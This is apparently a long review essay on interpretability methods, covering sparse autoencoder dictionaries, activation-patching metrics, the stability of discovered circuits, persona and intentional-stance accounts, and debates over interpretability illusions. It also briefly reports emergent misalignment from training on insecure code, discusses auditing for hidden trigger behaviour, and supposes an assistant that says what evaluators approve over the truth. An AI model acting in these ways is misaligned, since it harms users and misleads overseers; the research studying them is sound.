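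In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a version that makes definite predictions. They assume that each of a model's activations is a sum of at most K atomic features, that the features' directions are distinct enough for us to work out their strengths, and that every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other exact dictionary needs at least K features for some inputs, and that one with fewer entries than the atomic dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs.

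The paper's example is a person who often sees a tree beside a pavement and invents a single word for the pair. To mention a tree on its own, that person would need a second word that cancels the pavement, which saves nothing over having separate words for "tree" and "pavement". The theorem requires the strengths of features to vary, so it doesn't exclude a "blue square" feature if every blue square produces identical activations. Whether the theory fits a real model therefore depends on how independently the model's features vary, which nobody can determine from the theorem.

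The theory predicts that small dictionaries find the most common atomic features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, using dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a counterpart in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard set of directions that depends heavily on the data.

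Earlier studies found that a broad feature often splits into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues saw a feature for words beginning with "a" become less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recover as it grew further. The initial drop in accuracy disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest. Some splitting may therefore come from a sparsity limit that is too tight.

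These results are good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes share a core of features. They are also compatible with the findings of Leask and colleagues, who found counterparts for more than half of the 1,536 features in a dictionary half the size. But a feature can persist without being atomic, and around 30% of the features didn't persist. The theory also doesn't answer the objection about tacit representation, because it describes what activations contain, and they might contain no feature for the goal of a computation spread over many steps, or for its reasons.

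### Which dictionary for which task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Their own tests gave no general rule for choosing a size. On eight datasets, they measured how well a single feature could detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text, and the best size depended on the dataset. On two datasets, they also removed the features most relevant to one category and checked whether other categories could still be recognised. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not at every step up in size.

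In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and tested the resulting dictionaries on a standard set of eight tests. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens often reconstructed activations and detected a concept with one feature about as well as dictionaries trained on 500 million. Results for removing unwanted knowledge from the model depended much more on the settings, and more data didn't reliably improve them.

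The features needed far more data. After training on 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features in one type of dictionary closely matched those of the version trained on 500 million tokens. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Detecting a concept may therefore not require reproducible features, but claiming to have found a particular unit inside the model does.

Training on random samples gave better reconstructions and more precise interventions, while training on samples chosen for variety gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, aims and experimental settings make it hard to draw conclusions about how effective sparse autoencoders are.

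For tasks that need stable features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and was competitive on the standard tests. The drawback is having to train several dictionaries.

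Lim and colleagues may have found a way to choose features that takes less computation. They could rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 87% of the time, using six measurements of a single dictionary. The best single measurement, at 82%, was how close a feature's direction lay to those of its neighbours in the same dictionary. How often a feature was active gave only 61% alone. Features with close neighbours reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. The method also worked on larger Pythia models, and it reached 77% on GPT-2 Small after they rescaled the measurements for that model.

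## What counts as the output of a language model

Researchers usually test whether a feature or a circuit matters by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes. But a language model's output can reasonably be described in several ways, and a component that matters under one description may not matter under another.

### Five functions of one set of weights

Sun and Toneva define a language model as a function from text to one score for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so it produces 50,257 scores for any text. Researchers call these scores logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Other common descriptions of the output need something besides the weights:

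| Input | Output | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | A score for every token | Nothing |
| Any text | The top-ranked token | A rule that keeps only the highest score |
| A prompt that mentions two people | One name's score minus the other's | A choice of prompts and of two tokens |
| A prompt | Sampled text | A rule for drawing tokens, random numbers and a stopping point |
| A conversation | A character's reply | A format that marks who is speaking, and a judgement about which texts amount to the same reply |

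The top-ranked token and the score difference both follow from the full list of scores, so these descriptions don't conflict. One prompt can lead to many sampled texts, so to get a function in the mathematical sense, we have to either count the random numbers used in sampling as another input or treat the output as a probability for every possible text. A character's reply is the coarsest description, since "Yes, it's open" and "It is open, yes" are different token sequences but the same answer.

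An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that a model should complete a sentence with "Mary", and that researchers try removing each of two components:

| | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of "John" | All other tokens together | Top token | Score difference between the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Mary | 1.10 |
| Without component A | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Mary | 0.62 |
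| Without component B | 0.52 | 0.173 | 0.307 | Mary | 1.10 |

Neither component matters if the output is the top token, because the ranking stays the same. Both matter equally if the output is the probability of "Mary", which falls from 0.60 to 0.52 in each case. Only component A matters if the output is the score difference, which is the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities. Component B seems to make names in general more likely.

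Small changes in token probabilities compound when text is sampled. If the probability of the most likely token fell from 0.60 to 0.52 at each of ten successive steps, the chance of sampling all ten most likely tokens would drop from 0.6% to 0.14%, but a program that always picked the most likely token would still write the same text.

### Metrics and ablations

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares versions of activation patching, another name for an interchange intervention. The source is a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the base is a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". If swapping in one component's activations from the source prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component is probably important for the answer.

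Zhang and Nanda applied this to GPT-2's attention heads, using 500 prompts from the name-completion task. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the second mention of the giver with the other person's name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Earlier researchers had found two heads that work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda detected both when they measured the score difference, but only one when they measured the right name's probability.

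In the corrupted runs, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 required for detection. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005, and they detected neither head by this measure.

They recommend the score difference, partly because it ignores heads that, like component B, raise the scores of all names. That is a good reason when studying how the model chooses between two people, but component B is part of why the model writes a name at all. The score difference can also make a circuit's task easier. The two GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found had 100% accuracy, but this meant only that the right name was more probable than the other name, so a third word could have ranked above both.

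The way researchers corrupt the prompt also affects what they find. One method adds random noise to the numbers that represent a word, and another swaps the names. In ordinary runs, the heads that copy names into the answer direct 58% of their attention to the right name. Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the names preserved this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged, while noise split the attention 26% to 21%. Noise seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove information from it. They also missed most of the three main name-copying heads when they corrupted the second mention of the giver, but almost every technique found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

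*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested whole circuits. Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and calculating what percentage of the full model's score difference remains. The paper that first described GPT-2's circuit for the name task reported 87%. When Miller and colleagues disabled individual connections instead of whole components, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100%. Some other combinations of choices gave results below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher score than the right one.

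Even the order of averaging changed the result. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 6/5, or 120%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 150%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave a higher figure for the real circuit.

The choice of ablation, or how to disable a component, also affects what a circuit has to include. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carries, while replacing it with its average over similar prompts removes only what varies among them. Every prompt in the name task calls for a name, so averaging can leave in place whatever makes the model write a name. Setting activations to zero removes that mechanism unless the circuit includes it.

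Miller and colleagues confirmed the point on a tiny transformer whose weights came from a program, so they knew its algorithm. The transformer calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's values with zeros therefore changes the model's output, but replacing them with values from another input does not. All three search methods they tried perfectly recovered the correct circuit for the ablation used. Circuits found with different ablations can differ without conflicting, because they explain different functions.

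### Circuits that change with the prompts

Even when researchers keep the metric and the ablation fixed, a search can find a different circuit if the prompts change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measures this on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using the name task, subject-verb agreement, and a task in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. In one test, the researchers drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each. Overlap here means the share of all connections in either circuit that belong to both:

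| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Average rate of disagreement with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original set | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating a new set | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, reusing the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts did. The rows aren't fully comparable, though, because subject-verb agreement had no paraphrased prompts.

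Some of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers intervened on GPT-2's connections one at a time, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they estimated these effects with the faster approximations that searches usually use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

The search settings also mattered. On the year task, two searches of one Llama model found circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only 3 connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model at almost the same rate, 20% and 19%. Overlaps were similarly low on the name task, but there the circuits disagreed with this model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little from them about good circuits.

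The researchers point out that an unstable search doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since more prompts or better approximations might remove some of the variation. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation by improving the approximation. The standard method multiplies an activation's total change by the output's average sensitivity to it. Their method multiplies each small change by the sensitivity at that stage and adds up the results. Suppose one input is changed into another in two equal steps, and an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, while the sensitivity is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, while the sensitivity is 0. Their method gives the real effect, 1.8, while the standard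 method gives 1. The circuits their method found from four samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as the standard method's circuits did.

Differences in wording were harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every possible wording. They cite the earlier study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, although its average overlap for paraphrases was 0.80. The two studies may differ because the earlier one averaged each connection's importance over many prompts, which could hide differences between individual prompts.

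A lack of shared connections doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses different algorithms for the two groups, since Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections but interchangeable internal values. Wu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and used it to intervene on another. The intervention made the model favour singular verbs, which suggests a real difference in function, but this is only one case.

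They propose that researchers could define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help predict where an intervention will work. Each task would then have one circuit by definition, so researchers could no longer present that as a discovery.

Wu and colleagues are less worried about the extreme faithfulness scores on some prompts. For one prompt, the response of a circuit of 31 connections differed from the full model's by 27%, while a larger circuit's differed by about 8,000%. Such figures arise mainly when the full model barely responds to the change in the prompt. If the full model's response is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.081, a gap of only 0.08 is an error of 8,000%.

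The result also depends on the size of the parts researchers look for. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for circuits on six tasks, with 1,000 examples of each. They searched once using whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and once using single neurons. The parts that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89% of an example's circuit when the parts were components, but only 4% when they were neurons.

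But the component circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific. These figures come from one search method, and a second method found quite different components. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the first method's circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

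Some circuit searches give stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three searches for a circuit that handles animacy, using different random seeds and subsets of prompts. The resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0.

### The model as an author of characters

Chatbot users usually care about the chatbot's replies, which can be hundreds of tokens long. To get a reply, the developer's software writes the conversation as a script with parts for a user and an assistant, and the model continues the assistant's part. Several writers therefore describe the output as the behaviour of a character.

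*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous author janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics, and the characters in the model's text to things that develop under those laws. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one set of goals in the model, because the same weights can continue the speech of an honest character or a dishonest one. If this view is right, changing the prompt can change many traits at once.

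*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) predicts that a chatbot playing twenty questions may never settle on an object, whereas a person playing fairly chooses one at the start. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. The token probabilities already contain this result, but they don't make it obvious that the likely answers have anything in common. The result also depends on more than the weights, because newer chatbots can write down a choice in private reasoning before they reply.

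Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to commercial assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of this account, *The persona selection model*, gives the example of the company's assistant, Claude, which once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A human character might well make that offer, though nobody would have trained an assistant to do so.

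More usefully, the account predicts that if further training teaches a model to do something only a certain kind of character would do, the model will pick up that character's other traits. Betley, Tan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model did not. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and the training didn't produce the wider change.

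The control is the strongest part of the evidence, because the model learned to write much the same code in both experiments. Someone who knew only which code became more likely would have no reason to expect a difference in unrelated answers. The characters writing the code do have different motives, since only one is harming the user. But the result doesn't require a complete character, because the training might have strengthened a general tendency to give harmful answers.

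Evidence from inside models also supports traits more directly than characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits. The researchers find each pattern by comparing a model's activations when it shows a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it doesn't. Adding the difference to the activations strengthens the trait. Calling a collection of such traits a character adds the claim that the traits belong together.

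*A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated propensities. Researchers can test this definition by checking whether the traits rise and fall together, but it makes a persona little more than a pattern of correlations. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains.

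### Beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should describe AI systems more finely, in terms of propositional attitudes such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. The main challenge he sets for the field is "thought logging", building a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes as they change.

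Suppose an assistant is helping someone book a flight, and its log contains the entry "belief: the user can't travel on Sunday". From this entry, we can predict that the assistant will leave out Sunday flights, object to a Sunday return, and answer "non" if the user asks in French whether Sunday is possible. These replies share no tokens, so the link between them is hard to see in a table of scores. Finding a Sunday feature with a sparse autoencoder wouldn't be enough to identify this belief, because the feature could also be active when the assistant believes the user is free on Sunday or is only quoting a timetable.

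The edits to OthelloGPT's internal board are a simple success for this approach, because they changed its predicted moves as a false belief about the board would. Results for facts in language models are mixed. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model also wrote other text that fitted the new location. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested systematically whether edits also changed other facts that should follow from them, and found that editing methods often failed to change them. The methods might be at fault, or the models might store facts in pieces that are less connected than a person's beliefs.

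Locating a belief involves the same choices that affect circuits. Meng and colleagues used patching with random noise to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and the effect peaked clearly in the early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak was two to five times as high with noise as when they swapped the subject for a similar one.

### The intentional stance

Critics can object that characters and beliefs are loose descriptions that the observer imposes. If an assistant is honest in one conversation and dishonest in the next, an analyst can always say that a different character has taken over. An analyst who is free to add any number of beliefs and goals can explain any behaviour, much as Putnam could match a rock to any automaton by grouping the rock's states after the fact.

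Daniel Dennett gave the best-known reply. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and goals. He called the third the intentional stance. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance.

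Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. This "belief" predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that, so attributing it gains us nothing. Attributing a character to a language model is likewise useful only if it helps us predict something we didn't already know. An analyst who invents a new character to explain each surprising answer predicts nothing. To make a testable prediction, the analyst could say in advance how training on insecure code will affect the model's other answers.

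Dennett also explained why a complete low-level description can miss a real pattern. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. They miss the pattern if they don't realise that many other movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, an analyst could know the probability of every token in an assistant's refusal without noticing that thousands of other sentences would also have been refusals.

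This reply justifies using beliefs and characters to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that they correspond to separate parts of the network, and Dennett didn't think they had to. Researchers who want to edit a belief, or log it before it affects the model's output, also need the internal evidence. To get it, they again have to choose a metric, a set of prompts and an intervention.

The reply also allows for more than one good description. One analyst might describe an assistant as trying to tell the truth, and another as trying to say what its evaluators will approve of. Both descriptions might fit every recorded conversation. Researchers can test them against each other by creating conversations in which the evaluators would approve of a falsehood, but each description may still be right in some conversations and wrong in others. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett accepted that two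 systems of belief attribution could differ in this way, with no deeper fact about which one correctly describes what someone believes.

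## Whether an analysis should commit to one description

Researchers who look for mechanisms disagree about whether a network's algorithm can have more than one correct description, as an assistant's beliefs can on Dennett's view. Realists think a trained network has one correct explanation. Pluralists keep several descriptions for different questions or levels of detail. Pragmatists require only that a description serve a stated use, such as predicting or controlling what the network does.

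### The realist position

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This explanation consists of computations over the representations the network acquired in training, and the paper calls the ideal statement of it the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker because it requires only that the outputs match.

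They also set four criteria for a mechanistic explanation:

| Criterion | What the explanation must do | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network, not the software around it | An account of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote down |
| Ontic | Refer only to things that exist | The aether pushed the pen off the desk |
| Causal-mechanistic | Give every step from cause to effect | The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms |
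| Falsifiable | Rule out some possible observations | A new character for every surprising answer |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a single explanation by adapting the no-miracles argument, which Putnam made famous in the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, and this would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to networks, concluding that a network that predicts new data well probably has representations that correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on those activations have the right effects, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique.

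An explanation's success may show that it is close to the truth without showing that no other explanation is equally close. The definition of faithfulness also needs a limit on detail, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input matches every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation, but they don't consider it a good one because it is neither short nor illuminating. They want compressed explanations, and they accept that the right amount of compression depends on what the reader already understands and wants to do. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

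So even these realists choose the level of detail to suit the purpose. They still claim that, at a given level, the network determines which explanation is right, so a claim that an explanation is right can turn out to be false. They suggest Nanda's account of modular addition, in which the network adds angles, as a faithful explanation. In similar networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have since found midpoints instead of the sums of angles that Nanda's account predicts.

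### The pluralist and pragmatic positions

Williams and colleagues argue that there is no one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and find mechanisms nested inside mechanisms, with no level more real than the others. Williams and colleagues expect the same of networks, and recommend choosing the level that suits the research goal.

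A realist can agree with most of this, because descriptions at different levels can be compatible. The disagreement is over how to judge a division into parts. Williams and colleagues would judge it by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. This is close to the pragmatic account.

Pragmatic theories of explanation are older than interpretability. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the context determines which alternatives the answer must rule out. "Why did GPT-2 write 'Mary'?" may mean "Why Mary and not John?" or "Why a name and not a pronoun?" Peter Achinstein similarly tied explanations to the audience they are meant to help.

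*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a pragmatic position, citing the philosopher Angela Potochnik's view that the right type of description depends on one's purposes. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also argued for judging interpretability work by its usefulness. These positions don't make every description acceptable, because whether a description serves a particular purpose is a question of fact.

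### A direction that works although the network doesn't use it

These positions lead to different verdicts in the dispute about interpretability illusions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can change a model's behaviour in the intended way through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose two prompts, A and B, differ only in which of two people they name first. In one layer, two activations (p, q) are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. No later layer responds to p, even though it distinguishes the prompts. In ordinary runs q is always 0, but setting it to 1 would change a later layer's output so that the network answered as if the names were in A's order. The network normally gets information about the order from other activations.

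Copying p from A into a run on B doesn't change the answer, because no later layer responds to p. Copying q doesn't change it either, because q has the same value for both prompts. But suppose we copy the position along the diagonal, the direction that increases p and q equally. This moves B's activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), where their position along the diagonal matches A's. Now q is 1, and the answer changes as if the names had switched places.

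Makelov and colleagues call a direction like p "disconnected" and one like q "dormant". The diagonal combines the information in p with the influence of q, so a researcher might conclude that the diagonal is where the layer stores the order of the names. Parasite features combine two directions in a similar way.

They looked for this effect in GPT-2 on the name-completion task. They used gradient descent to find one direction in a block of neurons and another in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. Then they removed the part of each direction that the block's outgoing weights would cancel or, in the residual stream, the corresponding disconnected part:

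| Activations copied from the other prompt | Average fall in the score difference between the names | Answers that changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

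A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part took away most of the effect of the direction in the block, but almost none of the effect of the direction in the residual stream. Copying the whole block slightly helped the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the block was an illusion and the one in the residual stream was real. Such illusions should be easy to find, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in the block's activation space are disconnected.

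Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, repeated the search and got similar results: interventions changed about 4% of answers for the block and 70% for the residual stream. They judge a description by how well it lets us control the model through interventions. By that standard, they consider 4% a failure to find any structure, and so they see no successful explanation to call an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one job, and that three components with an effect of this size would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues object that the score difference also halves when the probability of a name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which hardly affects behaviour.

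Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions can reject a good direction. Their example is a tiny network from the original paper, which copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

If x is 1 and we copy h₃ from a run in which x is 5, the output is 5. If we instead copy the component along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, the three values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues think that h₃ really carries x and that the diagonal is an illusion.

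However, the h₃ direction also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that after removing this part, copying the h₃ direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject h₃.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Patching normally uses directions of length 1, which gives an output of 5. Rescaling therefore improves the result for h₃, contrary to what Wu and colleagues say. The test still fails on this network because h₃ never does better than the diagonal. Both give 5 with rescaling, and without it the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the result for h₃.

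Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer can give the diagonal the role of h₃. They think GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. This argument assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. They also consider whether the block contains two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because nearly every block of neurons between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

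Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case of this effect a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. The inputs determine which directions activations vary along, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that later layers ignore.

The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements. The direction in the block is the wrong description if the aim is to say how GPT-2 normally passes on the order of the names, even if interventions on it work. If the aim is to control GPT-2's answer, a dormant pathway is as good as any other, as long as it is strong enough. In the two-dimensional example, an observer can also read the order correctly from the diagonal, because p differs between the prompts. We can therefore both read and change the variable there, even though the network doesn't use it there.

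Some definitions of representation don't exclude this case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation pattern must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and an intervention on the pattern must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. In the copying network, the diagonal carries x. Setting the activation's component along the diagonal to zero reduces the output to zero, which would normally count as evidence of use. Replacing that component with its value from another run makes the network output the wrong number. The diagonal therefore seems to meet all three conditions, unless "use" refers only to what happens in ordinary runs.

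### What four purposes require

Someone editing a model's behaviour needs a change that has the intended effect and few side effects. A common method is a rank-one edit, which changes a layer's weights so that when the input contains a certain direction, the layer adds a certain direction to its output. Makelov and colleagues show that copying activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact being edited. Makelov and colleagues think this explains why Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits succeeded in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

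Several descriptions of where a fact is stored could support a successful edit, and some of them could be false. The requirements are stricter if the edit must also correct the model's answers about what follows from the new fact, or remove the old fact. An edit may add a pathway that outweighs the old one on the tested questions but leaves it intact, so a reworded question might still produce the old answer.

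**Predicting behaviour on new inputs.** A description has to be right about ordinary runs that nobody has seen. Suppose a network has been correct on every sum of numbers up to 100. "It adds" and "it looks up the answer in a table that stops at 100" both fit this record, but they predict different outputs for 250 + 17. Descriptions that differ only in their labels make the same predictions, and so do many that differ in their internal steps.

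A description used for prediction needn't mention the network's internals. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure, because different algorithms tend to fail differently. For example, a network that uses a single pizza circle should fail when its two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that there are too many possible inputs for a purely behavioural description to cover, so it must either leave some out or treat different inputs as alike. Knowing the mechanism helps most with inputs unlike the tested ones, as long as the same mechanism still operates on them.

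A description used to prove a performance bound must let us calculate the largest possible error, as in the proofs about permutation networks. Several descriptions can do this, and none of them has to help us understand the network. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input proves what it outputs for that input, and a record for every input proves its accuracy without explaining anything. The best description for a proof may also be too complicated to learn from.

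Suppose a model behaves well except when a rare phrase appears in the prompt. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1% chance of including it. A description could match the model on every tested prompt and still miss the bad behaviour. To rule out such behaviour, we need to know that no part of the model outside the description can produce it, which is much harder than finding a circuit that is sufficient for the usual behaviour.

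Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if swapping values along it between inputs from a chosen set barely affects the output, although other values would change it. An auditor wants to know whether some input outside that set could produce those other values. The direction in the block is a wrong description of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name, but it might still be a useful warning about what the model could do.

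Using several descriptions helps the auditor, because one may reveal a pathway that another leaves out. But the auditor can't accept two descriptions if one implies that a trigger exists and the other implies that it doesn't. Of the four purposes, auditing comes closest to requiring what realists want, a true account of everything that can affect the behaviour, though it doesn't require that account to use one particular vocabulary.

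### Making a purpose precise

Critics of the pragmatic account can object that purposes are often vague. The goal of making a model safe, for example, doesn't determine which of two circuits to prefer. Researchers could also choose a purpose to suit the explanation they already have.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers with a formal definition of an interpretability task. The researcher specifies a collection of questions about the network and how much each one counts, written μ. A question may concern an ordinary run or the effect of an intervention. The researcher also specifies a set of admissible explanations, E, such as circuits or linear probes, and a measure of error, D. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

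L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation e is the one with the lowest risk L(e). The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has that risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If the questions are equally weighted swaps and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

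We can apply this to the hand-built XOR network whose hidden units each take three values. If μ contains only the four ordinary inputs, "either but not both" and "one without the other" both have a risk of 0, so we can't use the task to choose between them. If μ contains the 32 swaps of single hidden values, their risks are 4/32 = 0.125 and 8/32 = 0.25. The description "the network adds two three-valued numbers" has a risk of 0, but we can choose it only if E includes descriptions of that kind.

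A researcher who preferred the description "one without the other" could include only the swaps that this description predicts correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent such choices and requires only that researchers report them, so that readers can see that part of the result was assumed. Once the researcher has fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, finding the best explanation becomes "an objective inference problem".

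This is a good answer for the later stages of research. It is less helpful at the beginning, when researchers may not know which questions matter, so the paper exempts exploratory work. The definition also limits pragmatism. If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest risk, a researcher should report both, because the purpose gives no reason to choose one.

How to resolve a tie between explanations depends on its cause. A network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for a behaviour, which the paper calls overdetermination. Better-chosen interventions can then help distinguish the explanations. In other cases, the admissible explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data, and narrowing the set helps. Preferring simpler explanations is one way to narrow it, but this can't decide between two equally simple explanations that mirror each other.

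If some explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions cannot reduce the number of perfect explanations and may increase it.

### Testing against random networks and rival explanations

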